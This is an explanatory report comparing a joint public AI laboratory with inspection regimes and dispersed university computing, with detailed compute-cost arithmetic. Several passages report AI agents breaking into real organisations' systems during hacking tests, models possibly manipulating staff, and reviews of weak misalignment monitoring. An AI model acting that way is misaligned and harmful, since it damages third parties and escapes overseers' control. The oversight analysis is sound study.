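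Having more developers makes a different kind of mistake more likely. Rendall and colleagues discuss the "unilateralist's curse", in which several parties can each take an irreversible step and the least cautious one decides for everybody. If nine developers judge a training run too dangerous and a tenth disagrees, the tenth can still go ahead. The error objection therefore supports having several groups that can study and criticise a model much more strongly than it supports having several groups that can release one.

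### Changes of government

A public laboratory needs money that legislators approve, leaders whom politicians appoint and a mission that a government is willing to defend. All three can change after an election, while a research programme or a promise to test carefully may need to last for decades. A laboratory could also lose its staff because of a government decision unrelated to its work. Rendall and colleagues give an example from early 2025, when the US Department of Government Efficiency targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal. The dismissals covered most of the federal employees working on AI, including those working on AI safety.

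A change of mission may be worse than a cut in funding, because the laboratory would keep its chips and models. One government could found the laboratory to develop AI cautiously, and the next could order it to race. Forethought expects that if a government had justified the merger by the need to beat China, leaders would find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead. Rendall and colleagues argue that the Trump administration has announced a goal of global AI dominance but shown little concern about whether superhuman AI would remain under human control.

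Defenders can point out that company priorities also change when investors lose patience or a founder changes strategy. A laboratory with many member states would also be less exposed to any one election. And the public may have good reasons to change a laboratory's priorities. Protecting the laboratory from politicians would make its safety research more stable but would remove one of the few remaining checks on an institution without rivals. The remedies for the power and politics objections are therefore nearly opposite, and a designer has to decide which decisions elected leaders should control.

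### Seven proposed safeguards

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts on AI safety and governance and proposed seven safeguards for an AGI project under the direct control of the US government. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should create such a project and mostly leaves the danger of concentrated power out of the study. The safeguards are most useful for preventing technical errors.

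| Safeguard | Objection it helps to meet | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules, dissent channels and whistleblower protection | Error, and some abuses of power | Concerns go to the project's own leaders and auditors, who may ignore them |
| Rules for pausing training | Error | Leaders can still decide to resume |
| A board with binding authority | Error and politics | How the government uses a technically safe model |
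| Internal audit and a separate risk-monitoring team | Error, and some abuses of power | The auditors work for the same government |
| A project to verify international agreements | Security, by reducing rivals' reasons to attack | Theft, and abuse of power at home |
| A division for intelligence and crisis planning | Security and politics | It mostly prepares a response to theft or a coup |
| Limits on research done by AI | Error, and some abuses of power | Someone must enforce the limits on the project's leaders |

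Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each large increase in compute, and whenever a model showed a dangerous capability from a set list. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that US agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to under one hour. Employees could make safety complaints anonymously to an expert panel through a representative.

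Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Before the laboratory began a major training run, used the finished model internally or gave it access to more systems, its developers would have to convince the board that the risk was acceptable. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody may be able to make this case for models much more capable than those of 2025, so the rules would probably lead to pauses.

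These measures would address much of the objection about error by giving sceptics inside the laboratory real authority. But they would not replace a rival that had trained its model differently, because an auditor who can find that a team ignored a warning may still share the team's belief that its basic method is sound.

The board would follow the model of American nuclear safety bodies, one of which has up to five members, with no more than three from one political party. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. Approving a new stage of development would take a supermajority. If that meant two-thirds, four of the five members would have to agree, so one party could not approve it alone. But Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a simple majority for lower-risk decisions, such as changes to the reporting rules. Three members of one party could therefore weaken the reports on which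 the board's other decisions depend. Requiring a supermajority to loosen those rules would prevent this, though a president could still leave seats empty.

The objection that a central project would concentrate power remains mostly unanswered. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety and leave strategic uses of AI to other officials. This keeps the board from becoming too powerful, but it also means the board could not reject a reliable model because a president planned to use it against opponents. The crisis division would prepare for a group inside the project trying to seize power, and could possibly respond with emergency shutdowns or military intervention. That might stop a group of rogue engineers, but it would be useless if the plotters included the people who command the military.

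Limits on automated research would help keep people in control. If AI made research 30 times faster, the laboratory could need at least 30 times as many hours of human review, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants a firm limit on the speed-up. A monopoly could keep to that limit more easily than a company with competitors, unless it thought China was catching up. Some Manhattan Project scientists later believed they had rushed because of wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore keep the officials who assess foreign progress separate from the people building AGI.

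### Compared with a few companies

Without a joint laboratory, frontier AI would remain under the control of a few companies, which already own most of the world's AI computing power. The public does not elect their directors, and one company could gain a large enough lead to dominate the others without merging with them. Forethought takes this possibility seriously, especially if AI begins to automate AI research.

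It suggests that governments could require the leading company to accept outside oversight and sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. They could also make it sell rivals the weights of any model trained with at most a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in method) used for its best model. If the best model took 10^27 effective operations, rivals could buy models that took up to 10^26. The leader would keep a limited advantage. Selling the weights, like sharing a joint laboratory's models, would create more copies for thieves to steal.

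Forethought disagrees with some supporters of a joint laboratory, who say that governments should prepare a good version of a single developer because rising costs will eventually leave only one anyway. High costs favour a small number of developers, but the number need not fall to one. If training AGI costs $50 billion and the total market for it is worth $120 billion, two developers that split the market equally would each earn $60 billion and cover their costs. Governments could also work closely with several companies through contracts, as they already do in defence.

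Competition also creates safety risks. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy in 2024 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer overtook it. A single project could set one threshold for pausing without the risk that a domestic competitor would ignore it. Regulation could set the same threshold for every company if the government wrote good rules and enforced them.

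A single government project and a group of regulated companies both depend on a competent government. If regulation fails, some companies can still expose or compete with the others, but nobody can do this if the government runs a monopoly badly. This favours having several companies as a way to limit concentrated power, but the argument is weaker if a single careless company could cause an irreversible disaster.

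Whether a merger is worthwhile depends partly on how likely people are to lose control of AI. Suppose a merger would reduce that chance by a quarter but raise the chance of dictatorship by five percentage points, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of losing control were 8 percent, the merger would reduce it by only two points and so increase the total danger. If it were 40 percent, the merger would reduce it by ten points and be worthwhile. Forethought puts the risk from AI pursuing the wrong goals below 10 percent and expects a merger to reduce it very little, because China would probably respond by speeding up. Someone who disagreed with either judgement could reasonably favour a joint laboratory, even if they agreed with Forethought about the danger of concentrating power.

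### Which objections reach other laboratories

The most serious version of the objection about concentrated power applies only to an exclusive laboratory, because only that kind removes its rivals. Other objections also apply to shared laboratories that have rivals.

| Type of laboratory | Power | Security | Error | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive frontier laboratory | Very serious | Very serious | Serious | Serious |
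| Non-exclusive frontier laboratory | Limited by competitors | Serious if it is near the frontier | Limited, since competitors may expose mistakes | Serious |
| Computing service | Small, mainly over who gets machine time | Moderate | Small if users choose their own methods | Serious |
| Testing body | Moderate if companies need its approval | Serious if it has powerful models with safeguards off | Serious if it is the only tester | Serious |

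A computing service spreads capability instead of concentrating it. A biased allocation panel could still deny machine time to researchers from one school of thought, but they could look for chips elsewhere. An attack on the service might expose unpublished work or stop hundreds of projects, but it would rarely give the attacker a frontier model.

Testing bodies may share blind spots with the developers they examine, and they often work with more dangerous versions of models than the public can use. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AI agents acted against real people and organisations in July 2026, after AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. A testing body therefore needs strong security even if it never holds a model's weights.

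All these forms rely on public money, so politics affects them all. A small testing body may be easier to abolish than an international laboratory protected by treaty. A public laboratory with a research mission, such as Genesis, is especially vulnerable to a new government with different priorities. Losing a computing service would hurt its users badly, but they would have other ways to do research, and no new government would inherit a monopoly on frontier AI.

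Countries can also cooperate on safety without merging their laboratories. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if an international monopoly proves as hard to negotiate as control of atomic energy did. No country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI, so each has a reason to share methods for preventing this. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

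## The case for inspection and dispersed capacity instead of a large laboratory

Governments could leave frontier training to companies and spend public money on inspectors or on many medium-sized computing centres. People who want inspectors think AI safety mainly lacks enforcement, which a new laboratory would not provide. The argument for medium-sized centres is that they would widen access to research computing, and it depends on few projects needing a frontier cluster.

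### Enforcement before research

The LessWrong essay against a CERN for AI assumes that weak enforcement and a lack of political will hold back safety more than a shortage of research does. It sorts the proposals by whether they would change what companies do.

The most ambitious version of a large laboratory would pause frontier development and merge the leading companies into one project. The essayist would support this but thinks the companies' leaders would never agree, and says almost nobody argues for it openly because doing so means calling for a pause. The most politically likely version is a new laboratory that builds its own models in the name of European sovereignty or trustworthy AI. The essayist expects that, without a pause, its models would stay two or three generations behind the companies' models. A centre for safety research might do good work, but companies could ignore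 it.

One essay proposes an international treaty that sets red lines no developer may cross, followed by an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA issues nuclear safety standards, which governments write into national law, supports inspections and coordinates help in emergencies. Countries protected the ozone layer in a similar order, agreeing on a general convention before adding detailed controls. The EU also passed its AI Act before it set up the office that is now helping to define the technical thresholds. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all called for international oversight, which gives the idea some support.

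One reader replied that they had assumed the safety community had moved on from the idea of a CERN for AI to that of an IAEA. The essayist answered that people who work on AI safety mostly discuss an IAEA, while European industrial policy, which has more funding, favours a CERN.

Companies would give up less under inspection than in a merger, because they would keep their models and their customers. But a treaty with real penalties takes political will, which the essayist says is scarce. The weakest part of the argument is the claim that research is not the bottleneck. IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium, but nobody has an agreed way to measure how close a company is to losing control of a model. Governments can agree on a red line without such a measure, but inspectors can't enforce it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing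 AI companies before the science is ready. Companies report scores on tests of alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the model to do well on the tests.

### What testers inside a company can see

The simplest outside test uses remote access to a model before its release. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model completed some that every public model METR had tried had failed. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were too easy to measure the limit of the model's abilities, and METR said it would need to develop more hard ones.

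METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic when it assessed Mythos 5.1 in September. The company supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made one employee available for an interview. It also gave METR ten working days of remote access with the model's reasoning visible.

Testers with remote access can see how a model responds to them, but not how the company trained it, what it does inside the company, or whether anyone there would notice if it misbehaved. To study those questions, testers need internal records and staff who will talk to them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a month-long pilot of this kind at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which assessed the risk of AI agents operating outside their developers' control.

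In October Anthropic went further and gave METR "employee-level" access to its systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Six METR staff can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk team, on company hardware and in a company workspace, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

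Preparing for an inspection can help a laboratory find what it has missed. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of records, which staff noticed only while gathering material for METR. Those records contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan, and found no other incidents as serious.

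Spot checks would almost certainly have missed these four incidents. If each one occupied a single record, an inspector who read a million records at random would have had less than a 1 percent chance of finding any of them. Inspectors therefore need to search everything, which takes broad access and a lot of computing power.

### METR's October review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic's defences include automated searches of what models have done and barriers that block some actions.

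*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examines whether the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was as low in July 2026 as Anthropic claimed. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report and call their review "relatively lightweight". METR had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced the wider access, so the reviewers could not use that access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

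The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

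An assurance that depends on models having limited capabilities lasts only until the models improve. Testers then have to show what each new model cannot do, and METR's hardest tasks were not enough to show this for Mythos 5 in June.

### Measuring a company's speed

A larger METR study, published in November, examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team spent 11 weeks on internal performance data, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration. The speed estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4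 when the team included other companies' models.

If a law had forbidden companies to double their previous pace, eleven weeks inside Anthropic would not have settled whether it had complied. Anthropic could use these figures to argue that it was well within the limit, and a prosecutor could use them to argue that it was far over.

Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable for anyone worried about a race, but the redactions also protect the company's commercial lead.

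Readers who see only the public version of a risk report can miss relevant detail, as Anthropic's August report shows. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version described the research speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

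| METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1 before release | Remote access for ten working days, company data, one interview | Could edit the summary |
| October review of misalignment risk | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
| November study of research speed | Internal data and about 15 interviews, without unrestricted access to systems | Could redact; removed most of the most informative evidence |
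| Embedded team, from October | Nearly the same tools as the company's risk team | No veto over risk analysis |

### Amodei's proposal

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for evaluators inside every frontier company, comparing them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He argued that developers must slow down so that work on risk can catch up. He also asked democratic governments to help set the pace of AI, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

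In November, Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and auditing, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also let the government block risky training. It would limit how fast AI could improve AI, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

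An outside tester measures a finished model, while an evaluator embedded in the company would check whether it keeps its safety commitments, examine how it trains models and report incidents. The embedded evaluator would therefore be better placed to notice if the company had skipped a test or trained a model to pass one.

The plan would achieve some of what the LessWrong essayist wants, because it would make outside checks legally binding. But it starts with American legislation rather than a treaty, and it would let development continue.

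### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry gets rules or regulators that serve its own interests. Amodei had acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation draws this accusation.

Anthropic has interests at stake. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all.

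When safety rules protect large companies, they usually do so by imposing fixed costs. Suppose a law required six embedded evaluators who each cost $400,000 a year. The $2.4 million annual bill would hardly matter to a company with $10 billion in revenue, but it could close a start-up with 30 employees. Legislators can avoid most of this problem by applying the rule only above a high threshold of training compute, which few start-ups would reach.

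Anthropic's record on state law is mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged a leaked draft bill from the company not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. The November essay is less favourable to the industry. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes with approval, Amodei writes that a federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies that obey it should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that wanted only to protect itself would probably have asked for the opposite. The charge is a good reason to examine any bill's text closely, but not to reject outside testing.

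A more serious danger is that companies will capture their evaluators. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with close personal ties to a client would generally have to withdraw from the audit.

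METR's conclusions in October and November showed independence, but it does lack a bank supervisor's authority. The supervisor works for a government that can punish the bank, whereas METR needs a company's permission for access. Legislation could fix this by making access compulsory, having a public body choose and pay the evaluators, and stopping the company from dismissing them.

### Do inspectors need a facility of their own?

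Inspectors who work inside a company can use its computers, so they don't need their own frontier cluster. They still need several things that no company should provide.

Inspectors need difficult tests that developers have not seen. METR was short of these in June, and inspectors at every company could share one set. Inspectors also need a way to search records independently. Anthropic used its own model to review the 9.2 million flagged records. That is sensible for an internal inquiry but less suitable for an inspection, because a model with a hidden flaw might overlook the same flaw in related models. If reviewing a record with a different model cost five cents, an inspectorate could repeat the whole review for about $460,000.

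A common facility could also ease the conflict over redactions. Evaluators could take sensitive evidence to a secure site, where a second team would check their reasoning without publishing the evidence. Staff there could also compare evidence from several companies, which evaluators embedded in a single company cannot do. Companies would reasonably fear leaks, so the site would need very strong security. The IAEA is again a useful precedent, since it runs its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, to analyse samples that its inspectors collect.

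Such a facility would be cheap compared with a joint frontier laboratory. Six evaluators at each of five companies and 200 central staff, again at $400,000 each, would cost $92 million a year. Even if tests, computing and security doubled that, the total would be less than 2 percent of the yearly cost of the European laboratory that the Centre for Future Generations proposes. The inspection argument is therefore a good argument against building a frontier laboratory for safety's sake, but it strengthens the case for a well-funded testing body. Belfield's plan for a shared facility also depends on inspectors.

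### Many medium-sized machines

An inspectorate would not supply chips to biologists or language researchers who need them. The United States is adding several research computers at universities, with money from different funders.

In October, Georgia Tech opened Nexus, a machine that received $20 million from the National Science Foundation, to researchers nationwide (Georgia Tech, 2026). At least 90 percent of its capacity is for the national research community, and applicants compete for time through peer review run by a national programme. Nexus will also contribute to NAIRR. Harvard expects to pay roughly $23,000 a chip, and at that price $20 million would buy about 870 chips.

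The Schmidt Science Computing Network is a philanthropic scheme whose member institutions own and operate their machines. NCSA, the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, will use a $334 million grant to install a system called Garnet, which is due to start in mid-2027 (NCSA, 2026). Johns Hopkins University and the University of Chicago are providing other machines. Machines can be large even when ownership is dispersed. At Harvard's price, the NCSA grant could buy about 14,500 chips if none of it went on staff or software.

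Universities can also work together to get computing power. The University of Kentucky's *UK partners with regional universities in super intelligence computing consortium* reports that the university has joined 14 others in its region in a consortium.

A medium-sized machine makes a great deal of research possible. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that four A100 chips would take 170 days to train the 6.9-billion-weight version of Pythia. If the work divided perfectly, 870 A100s would take about 19 hours, so a research group could test an idea, find a mistake and try again in the same week.

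Spreading machines across universities means that a fire or a budget cut at one site leaves the others running. If universities replace their machines in different years, some researchers always have fairly new chips. Local staff can help beginners, which may matter at universities that rarely win time on national machines.

Every site in a dispersed network needs its own engineers, cooling and security. A common application process can keep most of the savings from pooling by sending jobs wherever chips are free, as long as owners make enough time available. But owners usually keep some time for themselves. Illinois researchers, for example, will have reserved time on Garnet, a privilege that universities without a machine lack. Dispersal can therefore shift inequality rather than reduce it. A network that depends on a single donor is also vulnerable if the donor loses interest.

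### Which research needs one large machine

Whether a project can run on dispersed capacity depends mostly on how often the chips must exchange data. Separate jobs, such as repeated trials of one evaluation, can run in different cities.

Training one model is different because the chips have to combine their results after each step. Suppose several groups of chips train copies of a model with ten billion weights, and each step takes two seconds of calculation. At two bytes per weight, each exchange involves about 20 gigabytes. A 50-gigabyte-per-second link inside a large machine would transfer this in 0.4 seconds. A 1.25-gigabyte-per-second link between universities would take 16 seconds, so the chips would spend almost 90 percent of their time waiting.

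Developers can reduce the waiting by letting each site train alone for a while before combining the results. If the sites in the example exchanged data once every 100 steps, the chips would wait only about 7 percent of the time, although the model might be worse. This makes dispersed training possible for some purposes, but it doesn't help when a model is too large for the machines at any one site, because parts of the model must then exchange data during every step.

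Some scientific simulations also need fast connections. Amanda Randles at Duke University uses large machines such as Nexus to simulate blood flow through the human body down to individual cells. Neighbouring parts of the simulated body affect one another continuously, so splitting one simulation between distant sites would slow it badly. Separate simulations of 50 patients would be much easier to spread across sites.

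| Research task | Best arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a harmless evaluation thousands of times | Many sites | The trials are separate |
| Compare many small training runs | Many sites | Each run fits on one machine |
| Retrain or study a modest model with public weights | Many sites | A few chips are often enough |
| Simulate one large physical system in detail | One large machine | Its parts exchange data constantly |
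| Train a very large model from scratch | One large machine | Slow links leave chips idle |
| Test dangerous abilities with safeguards off | One or two secure sites | Every extra site needs strong containment |

Medium-sized machines should also worry inspectors less than large ones. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a machine the size of Nexus, with 870 chips, would need about nine years to reach 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked American order. One the size of Garnet, with 14,500 chips, would need about 200 days. An inspectorate with limited staff could safely leave machines of Nexus's size alone, but would want to know what was running on one as large as Garnet.

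## Can a public laboratory keep up with the companies' computing?

Isambard-AI, Britain's fastest public AI machine, has about 5,500 chips. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a site in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 chips. Olson (2026) writes in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* that the British machine "looks tiny" by comparison.

The chip counts are sound but slightly understate the gap. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* puts Isambard's exact count at 5,448 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100, the Nvidia chip analysts use for comparison. Some of the Memphis chips are newer and faster than the H100. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, named after the Memphis site, estimates that all the chips there together equal 276,000 H100s, about 50 times Isambard's total.

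Anthropic doesn't need all of that for research. Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity* quotes the company saying the site would directly improve capacity for its paying subscribers, and a public laboratory might have no subscribers. But Anthropic also has other sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company was already using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, before it rented the Memphis site. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving customers that year. If Anthropic did the same, its researchers had computing power equivalent to more than 100 Isambards.

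The largest AI data centers now draw as much electricity as cities. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the computing hardware at New Carlisle, an Amazon site that Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts in November. Colossus 2, a newer site in Memphis, had 946, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The data center figures are estimates, based partly on satellite pictures of cooling equipment, and about one in five may be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. An error of that size would hardly matter, because the gap between these sites and public laboratories is so wide.

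### One frontier training run on Isambard-AI

A training run's length depends on the number of operations it needs, the number of chips, each chip's top speed, and the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. Suppose a run needs 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked American order. With 5,500 chips, 10^15 operations a second per chip and 40 percent efficiency, it would take:

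10^26 ÷ (5,500 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 45 million seconds, or about 526 days.

The assumed chip speed is about right. *Isambard-AI*, by Isambard's designers McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, gives a total of over 21 × 10^18 operations a second with 8-bit numbers, which is about 3.9 × 10^15 per chip. Developers have usually trained models with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise but halve the speed. Nvidia's headline ratings also assume that a chip can skip half of the calculations because they involve zeros. Removing that assumption halves the speed again, to close to 10^15 operations a second per chip.

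The efficiency is generous. When Epoch AI estimates the cost of other developers' training runs, it assumes 15 to 35 percent.

| Assumptions for 5,500 chips | Run of 10^26 operations | Run of 5 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, 40% efficiency | 526 days | 7.2 years |
| 16-bit numbers, 35% efficiency | 601 days | 8.2 years |
| 16-bit numbers, 15% efficiency | 1,403 days | 19 years |
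| 8-bit numbers, 40% efficiency | 263 days | 3.6 years |

The right-hand column is closer to a current frontier run. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first known model above 10^26, and Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The largest published estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10^26, for Grok 4, released in July 2025. Developers now disclose little, so the newest runs are harder to estimate. But Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest runs would have passed 10^27 within six months of Grok 4. Under the assumptions in the table's top row, the Memphis site could repeat the Grok 4 run in about 52 days.

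A 526-day run would be a mistake even if Britain devoted the whole machine to it. As methods improve, the compute needed for a given result falls by about two-thirds each year. If Isambard's managers waited eight months before starting, they would need less than half as much compute, and the run would take about 253 days. They would finish a month earlier, and others could use the machine in the meantime. By similar reasoning, Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, with a plausible range of roughly six to 14 months.

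The whole machine could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, roughly as many as the training run for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. That is a respectable amount for a university, but Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 the largest company data centre could do more than 20 such runs every month.

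Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. A public laboratory with just enough chips for one final run would have to guess on most of the decisions that the companies first test in experiments.

### What a European budget would buy

Isambard-AI cost £225 million, which is too little for a serious attempt to match the companies' computing. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) proposes a European laboratory that would make a serious attempt, at a cost of €31.5 billion over three years.

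About €24.5 billion of that is capital spending, or $28 billion at an assumed $1.15 to the euro. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on capital investments in 2025, and in May Quartz (2026) reported projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. By October their plans totaled as much as $740 billion, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the European laboratory's capital budget about every two weeks.

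This comparison is a little unfair because much of the companies' investment serves cloud customers rather than frontier training. One developer's spending is a better guide. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Excluding staff costs, CFG's budget is about $10 billion a year. That is a quarter of Anthropic's current rate, but close to the roughly $9 billion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on research compute in 2025. A laboratory with this budget and no customers to serve could therefore have matched a frontier developer's research compute spending if it had existed in 2025.

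The proposed chip order shows how much timing matters. Juijn and colleagues wanted 200,000 superchips, each containing two AI chips, to be competitive by 2026. Based on Epoch AI's figures for Memphis, each AI chip has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s, so the order would equal about a million H100s. That was 2.6 times everything OpenAI used at the end of 2024, the year of the proposal, but 58 percent of what it used a year later. If OpenAI quadruples its computing power in 2026, as it did in both 2024 and 2025, the same order would be about a seventh of its total.

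So Juijn and colleagues asked for roughly the right amount when they wrote. If a government approved their plan today, the same money would put it in a much weaker position relative to the companies, and it would face the same problem again a year later.

One proposed fallback, if the laboratory fails to catch up, is for Europe to rent its chips to companies and universities that still need them. That would recover some of the cost, but probably not most of it. The computing power that a given sum buys has been rising by about 35 percent a year, so after three years an owner might have to cut the rent to about 40 percent of its original level to compete with new chips.

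A public laboratory could also rent its computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Anthropic expected access to its Memphis chips within a month of announcing the deal. Renting would let a public laboratory avoid the years that government procurement usually takes. The laboratory would still need tens of billions of dollars a year, and a European one would again depend on foreign providers.

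### How quickly a machine falls behind

Isambard-AI is as fast as it was when it opened, but other supercomputers have overtaken it. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by their speed on a standard test called Linpack. It put Isambard-AI 11th in both June and November 2025, at 216.5 × 10^15 operations a second. By November 2026, Isambard-AI had fallen to 15th and Dawn had dropped 25 places, even though that list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever according to TOP500 (2026).

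The Top500 ranking makes public machines look more competitive with the companies' machines than they are. *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*, in The Next Platform, points out that the list covers only machines whose owners choose to submit results, and that most of the AI companies' big sites are missing. The ranking also relies on Linpack, a test of high-precision arithmetic, which matters for simulating the weather but much less for training a language model.

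Isambard-AI is even further behind when compared directly with the largest company site. When it launched in July 2025, the largest site had the equivalent of 300,000 H100s, 55 times Isambard-AI's computing power. By the end of May 2026, the largest site had the equivalent of 760,000, or 140 times as much as Isambard-AI. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

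Slow procurement therefore leaves a public laboratory far behind. Bristol and its partners went from funding to a working machine in less than two years, where three to five years is normal. If a government had ordered a machine to match the world's largest site and taken two years to open it, the machine would have been about a tenth of the size of the largest site by then. If opening it had taken four years, it would have been less than 1 percent of the size. SpaceXAI, which owns the Memphis site, started construction in April 2024 and had about 100,000 chips there by early September.

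Britain plans to make AIRR 20 times larger by 2030. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total grew at that rate for five years, it would be about 98 times larger, and AIRR's share would fall by four-fifths despite the planned expansion. To keep its share, Britain would have to buy 2.5 times as much computing power each year as it did the year before. Cheaper chips would cover some of this, but spending would still have to rise by about 85 percent a year, so a £225 million purchase would grow to £1.4 billion three years later.

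British demand for computing may outgrow the plan as well. Salmon reports a forecast by the consultancy Technopolis that demand will rise roughly thirtyfold, from 33–40 billion H100-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. The direction of the forecast is easier to believe than the amount, because the starting figure looks suspiciously high. It would keep about four million H100s running all year, more than OpenAI and Google DeepMind together used at the end of 2025.

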